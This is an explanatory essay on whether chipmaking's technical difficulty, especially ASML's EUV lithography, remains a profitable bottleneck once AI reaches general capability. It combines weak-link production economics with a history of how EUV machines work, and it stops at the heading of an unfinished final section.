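# Does technical difficulty remain a moat after AI reaches general capability? The case of chipmaking and lithography

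## What the claim says, and what a reader needs to know about chips

In business, a moat is an advantage that protects a firm's profits from competitors for many years. Patents, brands and licenses can be moats, and so can technical difficulty. If a product is hard enough to make, rivals fail or never try, and the firm that has mastered it can charge more. Advanced computer chips are the usual example. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

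Much of the difficulty of making chips is in the thinking, which has taken very skilled people decades of physics, engineering and fault-finding. AI now does a growing share of this kind of work. Some people expect that once AI can do most thinking, value will move to things that are hard to build in the physical world, such as chips, the tools that print them, power plants and factories. Others expect capable AI to also weaken the advantage of companies that already build these things, by learning their know-how, finding other ways to make the same products and running robots.

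Some investors are already betting on the former. Goldman Sachs' *HALO stocks in emerging markets could extend rally as heavy industries surge* describes how investors increasingly apply the label "heavy assets, low obsolescence" to capital-intensive companies, while AI puts software and IT services firms at risk. But share prices only reflect what investors believe, and that belief still needs an argument to support it.

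### The argument, and where critics attack it

Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, put the claim in one sentence: value "migrates to the bottleneck and settles with whoever holds it." Their piece is a magazine commentary, and two of the three work in private equity, so it is better as a statement of the view than as evidence for it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

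1. AI makes thinking cheap and plentiful.
2. Some products also need inputs that extra thinking cannot quickly replace, such as machines, materials, practiced hands and time on a production line.
3. The supply of those inputs grows slowly.
4. Few firms control them.
5. So buyers with plenty of cheap thinking to put to use bid against one another for the slow inputs, and the profit goes to the firms that hold them.

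Economists call an input that production needs, and that other inputs replace poorly, a weak link or a bottleneck.

The premise that thinking will become cheap comes from the AI companies. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis 2026) quotes slogans from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and "intelligence too cheap to meter." There is some early evidence of what happens to people who sell work that AI makes plentiful. Candelon and colleagues report that demand for translation into Western European languages on a large freelancing platform fell by about 30 percent within months of ChatGPT's release.

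Many economists do not accept even this much. Binder (2026) complains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that one widely cited forecast found a small effect on the economy by assuming AI would stay roughly at its 2023 level for ten years. Catalini raises a subtler doubt in *Surviving the AI Moatpocalypse*, arguing that work becomes cheap to do but not to verify, because deciding whether an output is fit for use draws on experience that no model has been trained on. If so, this kind of thinking stays scarce, and the people who are good at it become a bottleneck alongside chips.

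Hardly anyone disputes that thinking needs other inputs to be productive. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that hiring more pilots does not help an air force much if it is out of planes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have 100 million times more transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's computing) on their desks than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive.

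People disagree about how much a given bottleneck limits progress. AI research needs chips for its experiments, and some economists expected this to hold back any gain from extra AI labor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that such labor has already sped research up about twofold without running into that limit. Davidson takes this to rule out the strong bottleneck views, but not a limit that takes effect somewhat later. Software research is a favorable case for this argument because it requires no construction. But a critic of the strong bottleneck views would expect AI to find ways around physical bottlenecks too, perhaps through a cheaper method of patterning chips or algorithms that need fewer of them.

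Binder disputes the idea that physical inputs must grow slowly. In Binder's view, they do so today because factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. AI that could run robots would remove that limit, and physical output could then double roughly every year. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory expects a much smaller effect. The engineer estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots also arrived, leading-edge chip capacity would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year over the next two to three years, up from about 14 percent now. Its doubling time would fall from a little over five years to a little over four. The engineer calls the figure a guess, based on experience in fabs and published construction times.

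Some of the slowness is also a choice, because a cautious manufacturer can keep a product scarce even when the technology would allow it to make more. TSMC's chief executive has said that customers see its silicon as the bottleneck, yet Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that the company's capital spending stayed roughly flat in the years after a big increase in 2021.

Few firms now hold the key inputs to chipmaking, and it is hard to say how long that will last. In Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), a history of ASML, an ASML engineer tells the founder of a Chinese competitor that even the blueprints would not be enough to copy the company's machines. Blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. If AI acquires or rediscovers this knowledge, the number of suppliers may not stay small.

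The profit may instead go somewhere else. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argues in MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* that abundance will change which scarcities matter. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, Imas proposed that the scarce things will be services in which customers value a human's presence. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, offered a counterexample in the same conversation. A Mongolian long ago, asked to foresee automation, might have predicted that people would get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy. Trammell expects that to continue but thinks either outcome is possible.

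### Making a chip

Making an AI chip involves several companies. Nvidia, the American firm that sells the most AI chips, designs them but owns no factory that could make them. It sends the designs to TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies in factories called fabs. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, from ASML, and the rest of its equipment from other toolmakers.

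Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. The fab builds circuits on it in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each. One machine lays down a thin film of material, a step called deposition. Another coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The lithography machine then projects a pattern from a master copy, called the mask, onto the resist. The resist softens where the light hits it. A wash removes the soft parts, and an etching machine carves into the material they covered. Metal such as copper or tungsten later fills some of the channels and connects the transistors. Between steps, instruments check the layers for alignment and defects.

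A modern chip takes thousands of such steps, and a wafer can spend months in the fab. The yield is the share of chips on the wafer that work. A wafer costs about as much to process at a 35 percent yield as at 70 percent, so each working chip costs about twice as much at the lower yield. Raising the yield is slow because, as the Samsung engineer explains, a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and engineers often find this out only by running more wafers.

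Each generation of manufacturing process, or node, is named after a nominal size, such as 3 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter). Printing smaller patterns well requires light with a shorter wavelength. Most advanced fabs use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light for the coarser layers and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest. Only ASML sells EUV machines.

### Three questions in one

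The question of whether difficulty "remains a moat" combines three separate questions: whether the product will stay scarce, whether the present leader will stay ahead, and whether the leader will earn the profit.

Lithography machines that could print smaller features stayed very hard to build from the 1990s on, and chipmakers never stopped wanting them, but the market leaders still changed. ASML had about a fifth of the market in the late 1990s, when its main rivals were the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Nikon then bet on a new light source whose lenses had to be made from a brittle crystal, and abandoned it in 2005. ASML kept the existing light source, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, and by then had 53 percent of the market. Even with that lead, ASML struggled to finance its next machine, which used extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Works in Progress recounts that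 in 2012 it sold 23 percent of itself to its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, while short of money for EUV. The sale gave them a claim on whatever EUV might earn, and EUV did not succeed commercially until 2018.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to scarcity, which depends on how much buyers want. Chips became harder to make with each generation, but Patel cites Jones's finding that the share of the economy that went to computing fell. Trammell interprets Moore's law, the long trend toward more and cheaper transistors, to mean that the value of computation halved every 18 months, because people were running out of uses for it nearly as fast as the industry supplied it. AI seems to have interrupted this decline in value. In mid-2026, an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were on the market.

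A firm's profit can include rent, which in economics means income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. If a toolmaker would keep building a machine for $100 million and its customers pay $150 million, the extra $50 million is rent. During a sudden shortage, any firm with stock can earn rent, even without a moat. A moat makes the rent last, because competitors cannot expand and bring the price back down. Where several firms in a supply chain are each hard to replace, as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are, how they divide the rent depends on contracts and bargaining power, not only on technical difficulty.

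### Two stages of AI

The claim's strength depends on what AI can do. General capability is the stage at which AI can do any cognitive task that a skilled person can do at a computer. Full automation is the later stage at which AI and robots together can do every task, including physical ones. The common term "artificial general intelligence," or AGI, doesn't distinguish between these stages, and people who use it often misunderstand each other. The Samsung engineer uses it to mean fast office work and treats robots as separate and unlikely. Binder uses it to mean AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

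AI had not reached general capability by late 2026, though it was far along on some tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. However, the models' judgment lags behind their coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

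With general capability, a chip company could have as many AI designers, planners and fault-finders as it could afford to run. At first, though, it would have no more fabs, mirror-polishing machines or repair technicians than before. In Amodei's analogy, these are the planes and the AI workers are the pilots, and each plane becomes more valuable as pilots get cheaper. Even Binder expects something like this in the early years: investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell.

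Full automation weakens the claim because machines can then make the slow inputs, including other machines. High prices for lithography tools would attract new factories, built by robots, to make them. A leader would keep only narrower protections: processes that take a fixed time no matter how many robots work on them, control over materials or permits, and a head start.

Much therefore depends on how long the gap between the stages lasts. Binder thinks robots would follow AGI without much trouble, since the hardware is already mostly adequate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's essay that weak links could keep the gains small for at least a decade or two, which would give the owner of a bottleneck ample time to get rich.

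Scarcity need not end with full automation. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work, and finds that growth then depends on how fast the stock of computing power expands. Chips would stay in demand in such an economy, whether or not their production still depended on TSMC and ASML.

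## Why scarcity moves to the input that is hardest to expand

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The quality of the other parts could not make up for the failed seals. As Conversable Economist recounts, the accident helped inspire Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of production, which Jones now applies to AI. If one part of a process is weak, improving the other parts helps less and less. Simple algebra shows how quickly those gains shrink and who gets the money.

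### A model with two inputs

Suppose a job takes ten hours, six of thinking and four on a machine. AI that does the thinking instantly cuts the job to four hours, so the same machine and staff can produce 2.5 times as much. Better AI cannot raise output further, because only the machine time is left.

Economists generalize this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given amount of each input yields. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution:

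Y = [a·T^(−r) + b·M^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is output, T is the amount of thinking, M is the amount of machinery, and a and b are weights for how much each input matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to machinery, firms raise their ratio of thinking to machinery by about σ percent. When σ is below one, r is positive. At σ = 0.5, r equals one and the formula reproduces the ten-hour job.

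In a competitive market, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. With this formula, an input's share of total income then equals its term's share of the sum in the brackets. Call thinking's starting share s. As T grows without limit, T^(−r) shrinks to zero, and only 1 − s of the original sum remains. Output therefore rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If thinking initially earns 60 percent of income, this factor is 2.5 at σ = 0.5 and about 39 at σ = 0.8. The table shows the intermediate stages, with the amount of machinery fixed.

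| σ | Output when thinking grows tenfold | Machinery's share of income at that point | Output when thinking is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 99% | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 87% | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 3.4 times | 54% | 39 times |

Machinery starts with 40 percent of income and ends with nearly all of it in every row, because the thinking term in the brackets shrinks toward zero. At σ = 0.5, the owners of machinery go from earning $40 out of every $100 to earning almost all of $250, about six times as much, without adding any machines. This is the formal version of the moat claim. At σ = 0.8 the shift is much slower, and even a thousandfold increase in thinking leaves thinking with a fifth of all income.

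The result reverses when σ is above one. Output can then grow without limit even if only thinking increases, and machinery's share shrinks toward zero. When σ is exactly one, the shares stay constant.

Jones's slides for a February 2026 talk list ASML's machines as a weak link, alongside the O-ring and the supply chains that failed during Covid, and add that bottlenecks "earn high returns." This is a general principle, not a finding about ASML. The model assumes that many owners compete, so it shows income going to machinery as a whole, but not how toolmakers, chipmakers and chip designers would divide it.

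### What past automation suggests

Once thinking is unlimited, output grows only as fast as the input that is hardest to expand. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data since 1950 to estimate how fast that might be. In its model, production consists of many tasks, and firms assign each one to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with the elasticity of substitution, σ, set at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

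Jones and Tonetti find that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. If machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42 percent, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

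These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast machines took over tasks. If the true rate was half the estimate, machines' minimum advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The main finding depends less on the choice of σ. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation still removes 57 percent of productivity growth.

The decline in computing's share of income is the same effect on a smaller scale. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent as computing power became far more plentiful. In the model's terms, the weak link was some input other than computing. For technical difficulty to remain a moat in chipmaking, demand for computing has to keep growing faster than supply.

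Jones and Tonetti also use the formula to estimate how much unlimited AI would add to today's economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited software would add only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and making it unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 but more than triple it at σ = 0.75. In his published essay, Jones assumes that cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs and still finds a gain of only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, the value that the blog Bayesian Investor quotes from a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

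Those exercises hold the list of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti let the list grow in their simulations of the future, which cover two main cases. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

In the slower case, automation continues at the pace seen in private business since 1950. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are about 13 percent above the old trend. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth, reaching 3.0 percent at the last point marked.

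In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the March version, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Mathematically, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The May slides raise growth in this case too, to 4.7, then 7.3, then 13.0 percent, and Bayesian Investor dates the last figure to 2040.

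The two cases differ enormously, but in both, the last tasks to be automated hold back all the others. Anyone who controls one of those tasks could do well for decades, even in an economy growing at 10 percent a year.

### When computing power can do all the work

Restrepo's model starts from the point at which people are no longer a weak link, and it divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit stay within bounds. Crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

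Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, computers eventually take over every bottleneck, because a bottleneck that only people handle becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy grows, until automating it is worth even a vast amount of computing. Workers can then earn no more than it would cost to replace them with computers. That amount stays bounded while the economy keeps growing, so labor's share of income falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

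In Restrepo's model, when computing power limits automation, the value of each unit falls over time and settles at a constant level, and owners of computing power get rich by having a great deal of it. Restrepo also takes the growth in computing power as given, so the model has no chip factories or lithography machines that might slow it down. Control of such a machine would be valuable because it could delay the abundance that Restrepo assumes.

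The model also shows how a scarcity premium can end. While no algorithm can do a bottleneck task, the people who can do it may earn far more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Once an algorithm can do the task, their pay drops at once to that cost. A company whose moat consisted only of know-how could lose its premium just as suddenly.

Physical work may take longer to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people do without effort, such as walking and handling objects, are often very hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model to allow for this. It finds that labor keeps a share of income permanently only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate, or if computing power stops growing. If physical work only requires a lot of computing power, it will still be automated, but later.

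Bara illustrates the delay with an example where an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing to replace as an hour of thinking. If computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, AI takes over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Labor's share of income falls from 100 percent to about 50 percent after the first takeover and to zero after the second. If computing power doubled every year instead, AI would take over physical work after only about 27 years. The 50 percent figure comes from setting σ between thinking and physical work to one, which keeps their shares of income constant. With σ below one, physical work would take a rising share of income between the two takeovers, eventually close to all of it.

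In the Brookings Institution working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Intelligence helps the physical sector waste less, but once its equipment is running at its physical limits, more intelligence adds nothing. Kording and Marinescu call this saturation.

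In their baseline simulation, wages first rise as AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead keep rising until AI has taken over the intelligence sector, then level off. Meanwhile, physical capital grows slowly and becomes more valuable to workers. According to the figures they cite, the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000.

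Saturation follows from the assumption that σ between the two sectors is below one. Kording and Marinescu take its value from research on labor and capital in manufacturing, a different pair of inputs. They acknowledge that gains need not level off if the sectors are good substitutes, or if technology keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones. A simulation that replaced a test run of wafers would be an example. Their best historical evidence is that information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite a survey in which AI saved American workers 1.4 percent of their time, but it dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026.

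### Why the models could be wrong

Much of the disagreement is about these assumptions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

One objection is that σ is higher in the long run. A company that can't get enough advanced chips this month has few options. Over ten years, it might redesign its software to need less computing, spread the work over more old chips, or buy chips made by a new method. Each of these replaces some of the scarce input, so a σ measured over a few months would overstate how much the bottleneck matters in the long run.

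Jones and Tonetti accept part of this. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is higher than σ, the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to expensive labor by giving machines more tasks. But they point out that estimates of the capital-labor elasticity are still almost always below one. The preferred estimate in a review of many studies is 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are a good reason to expect weak links in the economy as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about a single input such as an EUV machine, which could be nearly impossible to replace this year and fairly easy in 20 years.

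The elasticity of substitution between labor and AI could also fall over time. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the automation of computer vision tasks, including the fixed cost of training AI for each task. In the model, as computing gets cheaper, automation spreads by 2035 to 23 percent of firms, which account for 60 percent of employment. As it spreads, the elasticity drops from above one to below one, meaning AI becomes a poorer substitute for workers, and labor's share of income falls and then recovers.

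A second objection is that the history of automation may be a bad guide to AI that can do any cognitive task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. The model leaves out digital workers, who could multiply faster than people, and assumes that research will turn effort into ideas as it did before. It also has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey argues that companies have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks.

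That last criticism is the most serious for the moat claim, because the high returns that make a bottleneck worth owning also give other people a reason to get around it. Jones and Tonetti's faster case answers some of Coey's doubts, since it drops the historical pace for most of the economy and the weak links still delay the explosion by decades. But research is no more directed at bottlenecks in that case than in the slower one. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

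Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because general-purpose robots could match a typical worker by about 2030. The blog argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. This is partly right. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, whereas robots could build more robots, and the economy can grow quickly if its weak link does. But σ still determines how much a shortage of any remaining input hurts, and Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy after 2030. Fast growth would therefore probably help owners of scarce equipment, at least until robots can make more of it.

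Jones doubts that the weak links will disappear so fast, and cites the slow progress of self-driving cars in the more than 20 years since a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles. In the slides, Jones still predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Even the owner of a true bottleneck can charge only so much. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models an economy that needs both computing power and problems worth giving to AI. If computing power is scarce, its owners earn the full value of what AI can do alone, and the right to work on a problem costs nothing. If computing power is plentiful and AI needs no human help, the owners of computing power earn nothing and the income goes to whoever controls the problems.

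Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create new problems for AI to work on, at a fixed cost each. Suppose AI produces $80 of value on a problem and a new problem costs $30 to set up. If owners charge $80 for access to a problem, entrepreneurs will create more problems until the price falls to $30. The remaining $50 goes to computing power, which has become scarce again. If setting up a problem costs more than $80, no one creates new ones, and the existing owners keep the full $80.

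Likewise, the price of a lithography machine can stay far above ASML's costs only while a newcomer would have to spend more than that price to develop and build one that works as well.

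## How an EUV lithography machine works and why it took decades

To compete with ASML in EUV, a company would have to develop a machine that has more than 100,000 parts and prints with light that both air and glass absorb. ASML took 22 years to get from the start of its EUV program in 1997 to the first phones with EUV-printed chips in 2019. How much of that time a rival could save depends on what ASML and its partners spent it on.

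A formula called the Rayleigh criterion explains why anyone went to the trouble. It gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print, and ASML writes it as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the feature and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the photoresist and mask design, and cannot physically go below 0.25.

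The best DUV machines use 193-nanometer light and have an NA of 1.35. If k1 is 0.3, they can print features of 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nanometers. A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nanometers, so at the same k1 it can print features of about 12 nanometers.

Chipmakers can also get finer patterns out of DUV by exposing the same layer several times. Works in Progress estimates that on a 7-nanometer node, one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of DUV patterning. EUV therefore had to be fast and reliable enough to cost less than repeating the older process. Achieving that was much harder than getting EUV to print at all.

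### From tin droplet to wafer

An EUV machine makes its light from tin. According to ASML's *Light & lasers*, a generator shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 25 thousandths of a millimeter across, into a vacuum chamber at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser, explains that without the first pulse much of the energy would miss, because a round droplet is smaller than the spot the laser focuses on.

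Only a few percent of the laser's energy becomes EUV light, so a source needs more than 20 kilowatts of laser power to deliver 200 watts (Laser Focus World, 2017). If the source is too weak, the machine still prints correct patterns, but each exposure takes longer and the machine produces too few wafers to pay for itself. According to *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML (Hofman, 2022), reaching 250 watts allowed the machine to process 125 wafers an hour and convinced the company that development was nearly finished.

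Some of the tin lands on the collector, the curved mirror that gathers light from the plasma. The dirtier the collector gets, the sooner the fab has to stop the machine and replace the mirror. According to Works in Progress, engineers from ASML and TSMC made the collector last longer by redesigning the source to produce the same amount of light from droplets half the size.

The light travels from the collector to a set of mirrors that shape the beam, then to the mask, and then to the projection mirrors, which shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. The whole path runs through a vacuum. Even a perfectly polished surface reflects very little EUV light, so ZEISS, the German company that makes the optics, coats its mirrors with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light,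 and the spacing makes these reflections add up to as much as 70 percent. The light meets about ten reflecting surfaces, including the mask, so at 70 percent each, less than 3 percent of it reaches the wafer. This is another reason the source has to be so powerful.

*Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2019), a presentation by a Zeiss engineer, lists how precise the mirrors have to be. The thickness of the layers can vary by less than 0.2 percent, because otherwise the reflections fall out of step and weaken one another. The surface's overall shape has to be accurate to within 50 picometers (a picometer is a thousandth of a nanometer), or the image is distorted. Ripples of more than 80 picometers scatter light into areas that should stay dark, and roughness on a still finer scale has to stay below 100 picometers or light is lost altogether. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany,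 an error of 50 picometers would be a bump a tenth of a millimeter high. Zeiss reaches this precision by repeatedly measuring the surface and correcting it with polishing tools and ion beams.

The mirrors also have to stay in position. A tiny tilt moves the image on the wafer, so motors hold each mirror steady enough that a beam it aimed at the moon would land within 20 centimeters of its target. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the light warms the optics by only thousandths of a degree, but even that would distort the image enough to ruin chips if it weren't corrected.

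The machine exposes each pattern gradually, sweeping the mask through a narrow slit of light while the wafer moves in the opposite direction. It repeats this almost 100 times on each wafer. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of up to 7 g for the tables that carry the wafers and 15 g for the mask (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object). Slower tables would mean fewer wafers an hour. If the mask and wafer get out of step, or the tables vibrate, the pattern smears or lands in the wrong place, so sensors measure the wafer's position 20,000 times a second, with an accuracy of about 60 picometers.

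A chip can need as many as 100 patterns, and each also has to line up with the one below it (van den Hurk, 2021, *Aligning lithography to the nanometer*). Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay". ASML's product roadmap lists an overlay error of 0.9 nanometers for the NXE:3800E, its current standard EUV machine, and 1.5 nanometers for the first model that chipmakers used in volume. If the error is too large, a wire can miss the contact it should touch, or touch one it shouldn't, and the chip fails even if every layer is sharp.

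Improving one part of the machine often creates problems for another. A stronger light source heats the mirrors more, and faster tables are more likely to shake. A rival could meet each tolerance in a separate laboratory and still lack a machine that meets them all at once while running around the clock.

### Proving it could work, then making it reliable

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first EUV research to 1981. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images made with EUV light, and the audience did not seem to believe them. Also in 1986, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a similar project to the US government. The reviewers were scathing, and insisted that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometers.

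Funding for EUV came slowly. Intel approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. When budget cuts threatened the work at three American national laboratories in 1996, Intel organized a consortium of chipmakers to pay for it. The partnership between the consortium and the laboratories cost $250 million from 1997 to 2002, according to Sandia Lab News. Sandia assembled a full-scale prototype, Lawrence Livermore worked on the masks and mirror coatings, and Lawrence Berkeley measured the optics' performance. The prototype showed that EUV light could print the dense patterns of a chip.

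By then, researchers had spent about two decades showing that EUV could work. Intel and the consortium together spent $450 million, not counting government money or separate programs in Japan and Europe.

Making EUV reliable took nearly two more decades. ASML shipped its first two prototypes in 2006, to research centers in Belgium and New York State. A Samsung research site received the first pre-production machine in 2010. Hofman recounts that Jos Benschop, who started ASML's program, had predicted volume production by 2006. In 2019, Benschop held up a Samsung phone with EUV-printed chips and admitted he was 13 years late.

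The light source caused much of the delay. ASML repeatedly promised more power than it delivered, and customers complained publicly. The 2012 share sale to its customers helped ASML pay $2.5 billion for Cymer, the San Diego company developing the source. ASML and TSMC engineers then worked together on the machines until they could process 500 wafers a day, an average of only 21 an hour, for a month. By 2019, ASML reported more than 2,000 wafers a day under a customer's conditions for producing memory chips.

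Chipmakers also needed new masks, new photoresists and new design software, and a change in any of these could force changes in the others. Benschop says it took them one or two nodes to learn to use EUV well enough to sell the chips. Sales of EUV machines then grew quickly, and ASML shipped its 100th in December 2020.

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Works in Progress cites some estimates that the whole industry had spent over $20 billion by 2014. So the two stages took about equally long, but the second cost far more. A new competitor could skip most of the first stage, because researchers published much of the early work and EUV is now known to work. It would still need to go through much of the second, which depends on running real machines, finding out why they stop and rebuilding them.

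### High-NA and the machines of 2026

ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, still use 13.5-nanometer light but raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55. At a k1 of 0.3, the Rayleigh formula gives features of 7.4 nanometers, down from about 12.

Raising the NA created a problem at the mask, which is a mirror, so light arrives and leaves on the same side. A higher NA needs wider cones of light, and at the mask the incoming and outgoing cones start to overlap. Tilting the incoming light further would separate them, but the raised lines of the pattern would then cast shadows, and in Migura's simulations the image loses too much contrast.

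Zeiss got around this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, which narrows the cones at the mask in the direction where they collide. But a mask of the same size then covers only half as much of the wafer, a field of 26 by 16.5 millimeters instead of 26 by 33. A chip larger than that needs either two exposures that meet exactly in the middle or a new design. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes this as the main question about demand for High-NA. It matters for AI because the largest AI chips don't fit in the smaller field.

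The projection mirrors and their supports also grew heavier, to around 12 tons, seven times as much as before. ZEISS needs about a year to make a mirror and had to build new machines to measure how smooth the mirrors are, according to MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard*. The article cites reports that each lithography machine is priced at $380 million.

Intel received the first High-NA machine in December 2023. Two years later it accepted the production version, which handles 175 wafers an hour with an overlay of 0.7 nanometers (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). TechInsights says Intel is already using High-NA in volume manufacturing in 2026, while TSMC waits for the technology to mature. In 2022 ASML expected volume use in 2025, so this time the delay was about a year. High-NA was an easier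 step than the original move to EUV because it kept the same light source, but the short delay also suggests that ASML's experience makes each new machine easier to finish.

ASML is also still improving the source. In February 2026 it announced that a proof-of-concept source had reached 1,000 watts, up from 600 (heise online, *EUV Lithography*). An ASML executive told Reuters that customers should be able to process about 330 wafers an hour on each machine by 2030 (carried by CGTN, 2026), up from 220 on the NXE:3800E, today's best standard machine. In *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, van Gerven (2026) expects throughput to reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour eventually. If ASML keeps to its schedule, a rival that matched the NXE:3800E in 2030 would have a machine a third slower than ASML's.

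### Why only ASML finished

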